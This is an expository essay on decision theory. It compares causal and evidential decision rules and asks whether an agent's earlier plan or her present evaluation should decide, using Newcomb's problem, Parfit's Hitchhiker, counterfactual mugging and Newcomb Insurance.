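# Which of an Agent's Selves Should Decide? Time-Neutral and Time-Privileged Decision Rules

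## What does it mean for a decision rule to favour one moment of an agent's life?

Decision theory studies what an agent ought to do, given what she believes and wants. Its best-known theories concern a single choice at a single time, but real agents choose repeatedly. An act that belonged to the best plan on Monday can look like a plain loss on Tuesday, sometimes even when the agent's desires have not changed and she has learned nothing that her plan had not allowed for. A decision rule, meaning a general recipe for picking an act, must then settle whether Monday's evaluation or Tuesday's counts. Under standard theory, the agent should act on her evaluation at the moment of action. A minority of theorists hold that she should act on the plan that was best at some earlier time. One can also deny that any moment has special authority, though it is harder to say what rule would reflect this.

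### Expected utility and the word "if"

In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) defines a decision problem by the acts available to the agent, the possible outcomes of those acts with their utilities, and the probabilities of those outcomes. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome, and her wants need not be selfish. If she cares only about famine relief, utility measures famine relief. Under this definition, adding an act changes the problem, so an agent who can lock herself into a later choice faces a different problem from an agent who cannot, even if their situations are otherwise alike.

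The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities must account for how the act affects which outcome occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose a pass has a utility of 100 for him, the effort of studying has a utility of −10, and his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 30% if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30.

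That sum depends on what we mean by "his chance of passing if he studies", and the "if" can be read in two ways. Greene illustrates them with two sentences from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. "If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did" is certainly true, since the play exists. "If Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, someone else would have" is probably false. In the first, we suppose that something is actually so and ask what else we should then believe. In the second, we suppose a change in the world and ask what would have followed from it.

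Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the "didn't" reading. An agent who follows it treats her own act as a piece of evidence and works out how likely each state of the world is, given that evidence. Armendt traces the formula to Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965. For an act A and the possible states S of the world:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A, u is utility, and Σ means adding up the products for all the states.

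Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the "hadn't" reading. Robert Stalnaker suggested the simplest version in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. It replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional sentence:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S)

where "A > S" abbreviates "if the agent were to do A, then S would obtain". Lewis later preferred a version without such sentences. He took the average over complete hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now, so that EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions lead to the same choices wherever their background assumptions hold.

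### Newcomb's problem

For the student the two formulas agree, because studying is both evidence of passing and a cause of it. They give different answers in a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone. She knows all of this.

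| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let the predictor be right 90% of the time whichever choice she makes. By the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box and forgoes the $1,000, and she would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

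The predictor's accuracy does not affect the causal calculation, because the money is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing she does now will change that. If p is her probability that the million is there, her chance of finding it would be p whether she took one box or both. Taking one box is therefore worth p × $1,000,000, while taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

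Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who developed Stalnaker's idea in a 1978 paper, described the difference as one between an act's value as news and its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. Taking one box is good news about the million but does not cause it to be there. Philosophers have argued over the right answer ever since, but their disagreement matters less for the question of time than one might expect. Greene separates how to understand expected utility, on which CDT and EDT disagree, from whether to maximize it afresh at each moment of decision, on which they agree. An agent who follows either theory considers the acts open to her now, evaluates them using her current probabilities, and chooses the best, which Greene calls "straightforward maximization".

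### Selves and plans

A time-slice is an agent as she is at one moment, with the beliefs and preferences she has then. Time-slices are naturally called selves, and the stock example is Ulysses before and after he hears the sirens. One can use the term "time-slice" without believing that a person is literally made up of slices. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, uses it while expressly declining that metaphysical commitment.

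Decision theorists usually represent a single choice with a table, but they represent a series of choices with a tree. Its branches lead from each choice point to further ones, often after the agent has learned something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls such problems sequential, as opposed to static. A plan specifies what the agent does at every choice point she may reach, including those she never reaches. For example, a woman can have the plan "If he drives me home, I pay him", and it can be a good plan even if nobody ever drives her home.

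### Parfit's Hitchhiker

The main example here is slightly adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A woman's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and one other driver comes by. She has no money with her, so she offers to pay him a reward when they get to her home. She cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away.

The case raises the problem only under some further assumptions, which Greene supplies. The woman cares only about getting home and keeping her money. She feels no guilt about breaking a promise, and the driver has no way to make her regret it afterwards. She also cannot bind herself, which would mean doing something earlier that removes or changes her later choice, such as swallowing a drug that will make her pay. A sincere intention does not count as binding, because she still has the same two options when she gets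 home.

Greene also corrects Parfit on why she is in trouble. Parfit attributed it to her inability to hide what she believes, but the driver cares about what she will do, and her blushes are useful to him only as a clue to that. If she honestly believes that she will pay, but he expects her to change her mind once she is home, he will leave her in the desert. So the case requires that he can predict her behaviour better than chance. To make the case concrete, Greene sets the reward at $1,000, the value of rescue at $1,000,000, and the chance of rescue at 90% for someone who would pay and 10% for someone who would not.

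In the desert, before the driver has made up his mind, she can compare two plans. The payment falls due only if he rescues her, so the plan of paying is worth

0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100

and the plan of keeping her money is worth

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

These are the values of plans, calculated as if she could decide in the desert what she will do at home. On this calculation, paying is worth $799,100 more than not paying.

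Now suppose that he has driven her home. She is safe, and she will go on being safe whether she pays or not. Paying leaves her with the rescue less $1,000, and keeping leaves her with the rescue. It makes no difference which of the two formulas she uses. Her act cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, and it gives her no evidence about it either, since she knows perfectly well that she is home. An agent who follows CDT and an agent who follows EDT both keep the money. (This is where the case departs from the standard Newcomb problem, in which the box is shut when the agent chooses. Greene's name for a case in which she sees what was predicted before she acts is an open Newcomb problem.)

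So paying is part of much the better plan at midnight and a pure loss by morning, and she calculates correctly both times. By morning she has learned that he rescued her, but she had planned to pay in exactly that event and had counted the cost of paying when she ranked the plan first. New information can be a good reason to revise a plan, but this news only settles which branch of the tree she is on, without revealing any mistake in what she had planned for that branch.

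### Consistency over time

An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each choice point, she carries out the plan she judged best beforehand. The hitchhiker is dynamically inconsistent if she keeps her money after judging that the best plan was to pay.

A more familiar way to fall short of this is to want something different when the time comes. In Homer's story, Ulysses would most like to sail past the island of the sirens unrestrained and go home to Ithaca. He predicts that once he hears the singing he will want to stay on the island for good, so he has himself tied to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the story to introduce the approaches to sequential choice in the literature. A naive chooser assumes that every path through the decision tree is open to her and sets off on whichever looks best now.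 A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will choose at later points and picks the best course that she will actually carry through. A resolute chooser, as the entry describes the idea in the work of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, adopts a plan and sticks to it even where some other act would suit her present preferences at least as well.

Ulysses is sophisticated. A naive Ulysses would sail up to the island untied, confident that he would sail on, and would stay there. The hitchhiker can be any of the three. If she is naive, she promises to pay and expects to keep her word, but the driver, who can predict her behaviour better than she can, probably drives off. If she is sophisticated, she knows as well as he does that she will not pay. She would gladly bind herself to pay, but the case gives her no way to do so, and her foresight does not help her. If she is resolute,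 she will pay if he drives her home, so she has a 90% chance of getting there.

Whether the sophisticated hitchhiker is dynamically consistent depends partly on how we define the term. She always acts as she expected to, and she chose the best of the plans she expected to carry out. Some would accept that as consistency. She is still inconsistent in the sense defined above, because the plan she ranked highest in the desert was to pay the driver, and she will not pay him if he brings her home.

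Her case is also more awkward for decision theory than Ulysses' is. One can blame his trouble on the sirens, who gave him a desire that was not his own, and say that in his right mind he would have sailed on, but nobody has tampered with the hitchhiker's desires. Greene remarks that in such problems the desirability of an act changes although neither the agent's ends nor her information about its likely consequences have changed. Only her position in time relative to the prediction has changed. She would therefore satisfy a theory that required only steady preferences.

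### Three families of rule

Under a present-privileged rule, the agent judges each act by her beliefs and preferences at the moment of choice. CDT and EDT, as philosophers ordinarily understand them, are both rules of this kind. So are the rules followed by the naive and the sophisticated chooser, who differ only in how well they forecast. Schwarz (2024), in *Aggregating utility across time*, holds that the preferences relevant at the first choice point must be the ones the agent has at that time. He also holds, in a view that fits these rules naturally, that she should treat her future self as she would treat a different agent. Together, he observes, these claims make every decision problem a one-shot problem, and what she will do tomorrow becomes part of the circumstances. On this view, the hitchhiker at home keeps her money, because she owes her midnight self no more than she owes any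 other stranger with an interest in the matter.

Under an earlier-privileged rule, the agent judges each act by whether it belongs to the plan that was best from some earlier standpoint. She pays, because paying belongs to the plan worth $899,100. Versions of the rule differ in which earlier standpoint they use. McClennen's resolute chooser uses the moment when she actually made her resolution. Greene uses the earliest possible standpoint, which he calls "the beginning", and names the resulting rule inceptive maximization. Under his rule, the agent asks what it would have been best to plan at the beginning, even if she made no plan then.

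A time-neutral rule gives no time-slice's standpoint more authority because of when it occurs. It forbids the hitchhiker to side with her midnight self on the ground that midnight came first, or with her morning self on the ground that the morning is now, but it does not specify how she should decide instead. Counting selves would be a poor method. Suppose her self at each moment of her life gets one vote on whether she should pay. The selves before the prediction favour the plan of paying, and those after the rescue would rather have the money. Paying will then probably win if she breaks down at seventy and lose if she breaks down at twenty with fifty years ahead of her, yet her age at the time of the breakdown seems to have nothing to do with whether she ought to pay. A defensible time-neutral rule needs some other ground that every self could have reason to accept, and it is an open question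 whether there is one.

### Steady verdicts and even concern

There are two things that look like time-neutrality and are not.

A rule might be called neutral because it gives the same verdict at every time, but such a rule can still favour one moment of the agent's life. One example is a rule on which the agent always consults the beginning. A hitchhiker who follows it will say that she should pay when she gets home, whether she is asked in the desert, in the car, on the doorstep or ten years later. Her answer stays the same because she always takes it from the same standpoint. Similarly, a family that settles every quarrel by asking the eldest child gets the same ruling no matter who raises the matter, but the procedure is not impartial between the children. Greene writes in his abstract that in rational decision making "we must privilege the beginning rather than the present". His rule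 is an earlier-privileged rule with an unusually early standpoint.

Present-privileged rules can also be called even-handed, in an opposite sense. Every moment is the present when it comes, so every self gets a turn to decide, and each decides by the same formula. But no self gets a say in another's turn. The hitchhiker's midnight self stands to gain or lose $799,100 depending on what her morning self would do, yet under these rules that interest carries no weight in the morning. A rule can thus treat all of an agent's selves alike, in that each has sole authority over her own moment, and still favour one moment in the sense at issue here, by giving the whole decision to one self because of when she exists.

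Equal concern for all the times of one's life also resembles time-neutrality. Most people care more about pleasures that are coming soon than about distant ones, and more about future pains than past ones; philosophers call these near bias and future bias. Someone with neither bias would give goods and harms equal weight whenever they occur. That is a view about what to value, and it doesn't settle which moment's standpoint she should decide from. Suppose the hitchhiker has neither bias. Once she is home, her life includes the rescue whether or not she pays the driver, and it includes an extra $1,000 if she keeps the money. So she refuses to pay, even though she cares equally about every moment of her life. Conversely, someone with a strong near bias might still follow the plan that was best at the start, and pay.

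Schwarz gives a more general reason why the two questions remain distinct. Even if the outcome of a series of choices is the whole sequence of stages that the agent lives through, the utility of that sequence just measures how strongly she prefers it to other sequences, and her preferences can change. We must therefore still ask which time's preferences to use. Greene treats the two questions in separate chapters, with separate arguments, and answers them differently. He holds that a rational agent is completely neutral between times in her preferences, but that in her decisions she defers to the earliest time there is.

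## Why do causal and evidential agents abandon plans they were glad to make?

Under both CDT and EDT, an agent evaluates her acts afresh each time she chooses and gives her earlier plans no weight of their own. This usually does no harm. Suppose a woman decides at breakfast to walk to work if it stays dry and take the bus if it rains. She planned to take the bus in the rain because it is the better choice then, so if it rains she will still think it better. The value of her plan is the sum of the values of its parts, each weighted by the chance that she will have to carry it out, so she can follow the best plan by choosing the best act on each occasion.

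The hitchhiker's plan is harder to divide into acts that can be evaluated separately. She pays at home, but the benefit of paying, a better chance of rescue, comes earlier, in the desert. An agent who evaluates each act afresh leaves out benefits that come at a different point in the plan from the act itself.

### Harvesters and shepherds

Greene argues that several philosophers have described this predicament independently, each attributing it to a different cause. In Hume's example, two farmers have corn that ripens at different times, and both would do better if they brought in the two harvests together. But the farmer whose corn ripens first will already have it in when his neighbour needs help, and helping will then take effort and gain him nothing. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help with the first harvest, so both lose their harvests.

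John Broome's example is a shepherd who meets a wolf in a narrow pass. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch one scrawny sheep, but half the flock will die of fright or go over a cliff. The shepherd and the wolf would both do better if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then gave it his juiciest lamb. Once the flock is safe, though, the shepherd has no reason to give up the lamb, and the wolf can foresee this.

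To bring out the likeness, Greene puts the same sums on all three stories:

| Case | Small later cost ($1,000) | Large earlier benefit ($1,000,000) | Who predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's Hitchhiker | The promised reward | Rescue from the desert | The driver |
| Hume's harvesters | Help with the neighbour's corn | The neighbour's help with one's own | The neighbour |
| Broome's shepherd | The juiciest lamb | Half the flock | The wolf |

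In every story, as in the hitchhiker's, an agent who would accept the loss afterwards has a 90% chance of getting the benefit, and an agent who would not has a 10% chance.

Philosophers call the agents in such stories transparent, but they disagree about what others can see. Parfit's hitchhiker gives away her beliefs. David Gauthier, who revived Hume's example, supposed that each person is aware of the other's dispositions, and Broome supposed that the wolf can predict the shepherd's intentions. Greene thinks that all of them have confused the prediction with a tool for making it. His point that the driver cares about what the hitchhiker will do, not what she believes, also applies to the neighbour and the wolf. A farmer may be sincerely disposed today to return a favour but lose that disposition within a fortnight. If his neighbour expects this, the neighbour will not help him, even knowing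 his present disposition. Conversely, the wolf might let the flock through even though the shepherd now intends to cheat, if it expects him to change his mind.

So detecting a state of mind is not enough to create the problem. It isn't necessary either, since a driver who had picked up many stranded motorists might have learned to tell who would pay without knowing what they were thinking. The problem arises because the benefit depends on what the agent would do. Greene defines a reliable predictor as one who is likely to predict an act when the agent will in fact perform it. Without that reliability, the problem disappears. A driver who rescues half of all motorists at random will rescue those who would keep their money as often as those who would pay, and the keepers will be $1,000 better off.

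A puzzle of Gregory Kavka's gives Greene a useful contrast. A billionaire offers a man $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. He gets the money before the time for drinking comes, and he is free to change his mind. This looks like the hitchhiker's problem, but the billionaire is paying for an intention, whether or not the man acts on it. If the man can choose before midnight whether to have the intention, he should choose to have it, and after midnight he should drop it. He can make both choices by evaluating his acts afresh each time, and he loses nothing by doing so. Now suppose the billionaire pays only if he predicts at midnight that the man will drink. A man who evaluates afresh will refuse the toxin in the afternoon, the billionaire will probably foresee it, and there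 will be no million. (One may doubt whether anybody can intend to do what he knows he will have no reason to do. Greene regards that as a good question about intentions, but one that has no bearing on how well such agents do.)

Unselfish agents face the difficulty too. In Greene's example, a predictor offers to give $1,000 to an effective charity. If he expected the agent to decline, he has already given the same charity $1,000,000. An agent who cares only about the general good, and who judges each act by the results she expects when she acts, will accept. She can therefore expect the charity to get only $1,000.

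How often such cases arise depends on how accurate the prediction has to be. With Greene's sums, it only has to be slightly better than chance. If the driver is right with the same probability r about those who would pay and those who would not, the plan of paying is better whenever r × $999,000 exceeds (1 − r) × $1,000,000, or when r is above about 50.03%. Greene therefore thinks such cases are common. He suggests that tenure, marriage, parole and security clearance all involve other people's guesses about what we will do later. The threshold is so low because the payment is only a thousandth of the value of the rescue. If the payment were worth half as much as the rescue, the driver would have to be right more than two times in three. In real cases, people usually also have other reasons to keep their side of a bargain, such as conscience or the law, which philosophers deliberately exclude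 from their examples.

A single person can also play both parts. Greene's example is a runner who normally does four laps and cannot face them today. He offers himself a deal of only three laps, which would get him out of the door if he believed he would stop there. But he knows that after three laps he is likely to judge that a fourth would be best, all things considered. So he expects to run the usual four and stays at home. His later self would only be choosing the best option open to him, but because his earlier self foresees that choice, he gets no exercise at all.

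### When the box is open

James Joyce tells Newcomb's problem without boxes. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops a man on his way to the bank and offers him a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist predicted how the man would respond, and deposited $1,000,000 in the man's account if he expected him to refuse. In Joyce's version, the man doesn't know his balance. Greene lets him look it up on his phone before he answers. The hitchhiker then faces the same kind of problem, an open Newcomb problem, because she too knows how the prediction came out by the time she has to choose. So do the farmer who has had his neighbour's help and the shepherd whose flock is through the pass.

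Gibbard and Harper had made the same change in the paper that set out causal decision theory. In their variant, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box and sees what they are before deciding whether to take the other $1,000. An agent who follows EDT one-boxes while the box is shut, but here she takes the $1,000. Her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box, because she has already seen it. Taking the extra money leaves her with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if she found the million, and $1,000 instead of $0 if she found nothing. Gibbard and Harper were answering the charge that causal agents end up poor, and in their variant evidential agents end up just as poor.

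The two sorts of agent do not change their minds at the same moment, however. Suppose we ask each of them at three times whether it is best that she leave the $1,000, and suppose that the earliest answer would settle what she does later:

| When we ask | Agent who follows CDT | Agent who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Leave it | Leave it |
| After the prediction, with the box shut | Take it | Leave it |
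| After she has seen inside | Take it | Take it |

Even causal decision theorists accept the top row. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a commentary on a 2014 book by the evidential decision theorist Arif Ahmed, Schwarz thinks everyone agrees that before the prediction one should decide against reasoning causally in Newcomb's problem, if one could. The causal agent changes her mind once the prediction has been made, even if all she has learned about the box is that she can no longer affect its contents. The evidential agent keeps to the plan until she sees the contents. In the hitchhiker case, both agents abandon the plan to pay once they are home.

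Greene finds the evidential agent's change of mind stranger than the causal agent's. While the box is shut, she knows that the million is either there or not, and that nothing she does will change which. She also knows that she would want to take the $1,000 whether she learned that the million was there or that it wasn't. Greene thinks it odd that she still prefers to leave the $1,000 as long as she hasn't looked.

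*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) turns this oddity into a formal objection. Mary faces one box that contains either $10 or nothing and a second box that contains $1. She believes that the predictor is 90% reliable, so by the evidential formula, taking only the first box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. She types her choice into a computer, then sees the contents before anyone carries out her instruction. Whether she sees $10 or nothing in the first box, taking both will then be worth $1 more than taking only the first. She can therefore be certain in advance that she will come to prefer taking both, even though she now prefers taking only the first.

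Arntzenius thinks that this breaks a plausible requirement, which he calls Weak Desire Reflection. When an agent's later self differs from her only in having learned more, how desirable she now finds an act should equal her expectation of how desirable she will find it then. He compares the later self to a friend who started with the same beliefs as you and wants the same things, but has since learned something that he may not tell you. If he can only tell you what to do, surely you should take his advice, and a better-informed later self seems to deserve the same trust.

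EDT violates the requirement because of how conditional probabilities behave. Let O be an outcome, A an act, and I any of the pieces of news that might arrive. The probability of O given A is an average over the news:

P(O | A) = Σ P(I | A) × P(O | A & I)

The weights here are the probabilities of the news given the act. When the agent asks what she should expect her later conditional probability to be, she must use the plain probabilities of the news instead:

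Expected later P(O | A) = Σ P(I) × P(O | A & I)

The two agree when the agent's act gives her no evidence about which news is coming. In Newcomb's problem it gives her strong evidence, because someone who takes one box will probably find it full. Under CDT she uses only her unconditional probabilities for the possible causal situations, and each of these equals the average she expects it to have after the news. Arntzenius shows that a causal agent therefore satisfies the requirement for any news she could get before she acts, provided that she describes the causal situations in enough detail that each one, together with an act, fixes the chances of the outcomes.

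This result does not fully clear the causal agent of inconsistency, because it covers only how her evaluation of an act responds to news. She can still abandon a plan when the prediction passes from the future into the past, as she does in the hitchhiker's case.

Evidential decision theorists can also question the requirement itself. Schwarz points out in *Preference Reflection* that it is demonstrably false if "desirable" means "good news". Ahmed's counterexample draws on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern holds in every subgroup of a population but reverses in the whole. In the same way, an act can be better news than the alternative given every answer to some question, yet worse news before the answer is known. But Schwarz also considers a similar principle about which act is more choiceworthy, and he thinks defenders of EDT still need to explain what is wrong with that one.

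An evidential agent would pay to avoid changing her mind. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a Newcomb problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent gives them $1. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and probably find the million, so she pays the dollar. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells calculates that in a similar case with a 90% reliable predictor, she would pay up to $799,000 to keep the box shut, which is the difference between the evidential values of taking one box and taking both. A causal agent would look instead of paying, since she will take both boxes anyway.

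### The side of the coin that did not come up

In an open Newcomb problem, an agent who carries out the plan has usually already received the benefit. The hitchhiker, for example, is home when he pays. *You're Not One "You"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler game in which the payer has received nothing. Someone offers an agent a bet on the toss of a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wins $2, but only if a nearly infallible predictor expects that she would have paid $1 on tails. If it lands tails, she can pay the $1 or refuse. She accepts the bet, and the coin lands tails.

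Before the toss, the plan of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

and the plan of refusing is worth nothing, since a predictor who expects a refusal will not pay out on heads. After tails, paying is worth −$1 and refusing is worth $0. A causal agent refuses because paying can bring her nothing. An evidential agent refuses because she already knows that the coin landed tails, and so her paying would not be evidence of a win. Both would have been glad before the toss, and before any prediction, to settle that they would pay.

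The game is a small-stakes version of counterfactual mugging, in which someone asks the agent for money because of what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. Neither she nor any later self of hers gains from her having been the kind of person who pays, because the only self who could have gained is the one who would have seen heads, and that self never existed.

That makes the coin toss a harder test than the hitchhiker for anyone who wants the agent to stick to her plan. It also isolates the effect of the news. When she learns that the coin landed tails, she rules out the only possibility in which her willingness to pay would have benefited her. The bus passenger's news also rules out a possibility, the dry day, but she never expected choosing the bus to benefit her on a dry day.

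The post uses an analogy to explain why the agent who sees tails might be entirely reasonable to refuse to pay. Suppose Alice accepts the game, but Bob receives the $2 on heads and Clare must pay on tails. Alice cares about Bob and Clare equally, while Bob and Clare each care only about themselves. Alice and Bob both want Clare to pay. Clare refuses, and nobody would call her irrational for it. On this view, the agent before the toss is like Alice, and her two possible later selves are like Bob and Clare. If each self tries to do the best for the futures still open to her, the self who has seen tails has no stake in what happens on heads.

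The strength of the comparison depends on that "if". We are told that Clare is indifferent to Bob, but not that an agent who sees tails stops caring how she would have fared on heads. The comparison shows that the agent's refusal is coherent. Showing that it is right would require an argument that a rational agent should stop caring about possibilities she has ruled out.

### A bet on the Yankees

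So far, causal and evidential agents have ended up making the same choice. Arntzenius also has a case that is meant to catch the evidential agent alone. The Yankees are to play the Red Sox in a long series of baseball games, and they win 90% of the time. Before each game Mary must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She bets on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
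| She bets on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

If that were all, any sensible agent would bet on the Yankees. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose.

Suppose the predictor tells her she will win her bet. A bet on the Yankees is then sure to bring her $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2, so under EDT she bets on the Red Sox. If he tells her she will lose, a bet on the Yankees is sure to cost her $2 and a bet on the Red Sox $1, so she again bets on the Red Sox. She therefore bets on the Red Sox in every game. They lose nine times in ten, so she loses 70 cents a game on average. If she had ignored the predictor and always bet on the Yankees, she would have gained 70 cents a game on average.

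According to Arntzenius, the causal agent bets on the Yankees every time. She bases her bet on how likely the Yankees are to win, which her bet cannot affect. She learns nothing about their chances from being told "you will win your bet" unless she has some idea how she will bet. Her probability for a Yankees victory therefore stays at 0.9, and the value of the Yankees bet stays at +$0.70.

Ahmed and Huw Price replied to this argument in 2012. As Wells presents their reply, the charge against EDT confuses what Mary expects before the predictor speaks with what she expects afterward. Beforehand, she expects a bet on the Red Sox to do worse, but EDT does not yet tell her to make one. Once he has spoken, EDT tells her to bet on the Red Sox, but by then she correctly expects that bet to do better. Among people who learn that they will win, a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 and a bet on the Yankees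 wins $1. Among people who learn that they will lose, a bet on the Red Sox loses $1 and a bet on the Yankees loses $2.

Schwarz grants that EDT passes the test as Ahmed sets it up in his book, where Ahmed asks what an agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. But Schwarz objects that the test already assumes EDT, because ranking bets by what an agent should expect given that she makes them, using the evidence she has when choosing, is just applying the evidential formula.

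The reply refutes the claim that Mary knowingly picks the worse bet when she chooses, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between her preferences before and after the announcement. Before the announcement, she prefers betting on the Yankees by $1.40 a game, yet she knows she will bet on the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears. Ahmed and Price can call her blameless only by letting her later point of view decide, and defenders of the earlier plan dispute that it should.

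A more awkward problem is that the example may not count against EDT alone. Arntzenius notes that he assumes the causal agent has no opinion about which bet she will make. Wells asks what happens if she knows how she makes decisions. Suppose she hears that she will lose, and she is confident that she will bet on the Yankees. Then she must be confident that the Yankees will lose. For a causal agent, betting on the Yankees is better only if their chance of winning is above two-thirds, so she should switch to the Red Sox. But if she is confident that she will bet on the Red Sox, she must expect them to lose, and she should switch back. She cannot settle on either bet. She would pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series, and so would an evidential agent.

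Wells therefore designed the Newcomb Coin Toss to avoid this flaw. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either free or for $3,000, and paying gets her nothing extra. A predictor who has forecast her choice controls a light. If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it free, he turns the light on. If the box holds the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off. Otherwise he tosses another coin to set the light.

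Before she looks at the light, both theories favour taking the box free, which is worth 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000. Paying for it is worth $3,000 less. Now suppose that the predictor is perfect and she sees that the light is on. If she pays, he must have expected her to, and then the light would be on only if the box held the cheque, so she is certain to come out $3,000 ahead. If she takes the box free, the chance of the cheque is two-thirds, which is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying gives her a one-third chance of the cheque and is worth about −$3,667, while taking the box free means that it certainly holds the bill, which is worth −$4,000. Under EDT, then, she pays the pointless $3,000 whether the light is on or off. Wells shows that she still does so when the predictor is only 99% reliable.

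A causal agent takes the box without paying, whatever the light shows and whatever she believes about her own choice, because she cannot affect what is in it and paying always leaves her $3,000 worse off. So this case does separate the two theories. Wells also lets the agent spend $2,000 to choose without looking at the light. The causal agent doesn't need this option and gains $1,000 on average. The evidential agent foresees that if she looks, she will pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average. She therefore spends the $2,000 and takes the box without paying for it, cutting her average loss to $1,000. She pays to stop her later self from seeing the light, even though that self would share all her goals and reason by the same formula.

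## How can choices made one at a time add up to a worse sequence?

In the cases so far, something relevant usually happened between the plan and the act. The predictor made his forecast, the agent looked inside the box, or the coin landed tails. A defender of CDT or EDT can therefore say that the agent's preference changed because her situation did. This defence is harder to give if an agent makes two choices in a row, learns nothing relevant in between, and still ends up with a combination that she knew all along was worse than another. Arif Ahmed designed such a case as an objection to CDT.

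### Newcomb Insurance

The case comes from Ahmed's 2014 book, and Schwarz analyses it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. It starts with a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the prize in the opaque box is only $100. The agent is almost certain that the predictor has foreseen her choice. After choosing, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether his prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins her $75 or loses her $25.

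| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $100 + $25 = $125 | $0 − $75 = −$75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | $100 − $75 = $25 | $0 + $25 = $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $100 + $75 = $175 | $0 − $25 = −$25 |

A sophisticated chooser works backwards, so she begins with the bet. If r is her probability that the predictor was right, betting that he was right is worth 25r − 75(1 − r), or 100r − 75. Betting that he was wrong is worth 75 − 100r. Betting that he was right is therefore better whenever r is above 75%. She is almost certain that he was right, so she will bet that way whichever boxes she has taken.

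Knowing this, she expects taking both boxes to bring her $25 whatever he predicted. Taking one will bring her $125 if he predicted that and cost her $75 if he didn't, so it is the better choice if she thinks it more than 50% likely that he predicted one box. Whichever choice she is confident she will make, she will also be confident that he predicted it, so that choice will look best to her. Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who is confident that she will make it. Both choices are ratifiable here, so a causal agent can rationally make either.

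Whether she takes one box or both, if she then bets that the predictor was right, another pair of choices would have paid exactly $50 more whatever he predicted, and she can see this before she starts. Taking both boxes and betting that he was right pays $25, whereas taking one box and betting that he was wrong pays $75. Taking one box and betting that he was right pays $125 or −$75, depending on his prediction, whereas taking both and betting that he was wrong pays $175 or −$25.

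Ahmed challenges the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that doing so is sure to leave the agent $1,000 better off than taking one. The argument relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences: you should not make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative series would make you better off. In Newcomb Insurance, a causal agent violates the sequential principle. Ahmed says that if her defenders reject it for that reason, they leave the principle for single acts "completely unmotivated" and so leave the argument for two-boxing without support.

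An evidential agent also takes one box and bets that the predictor was right, so she too could have had $50 more in either column. But she does not accept the column-by-column argument. She values taking both boxes and betting against the predictor at about −$25, because he would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty. She values the pair she chooses at nearly $125, and would choose the same pair if she could settle both choices at once.

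### Only one choice at a time

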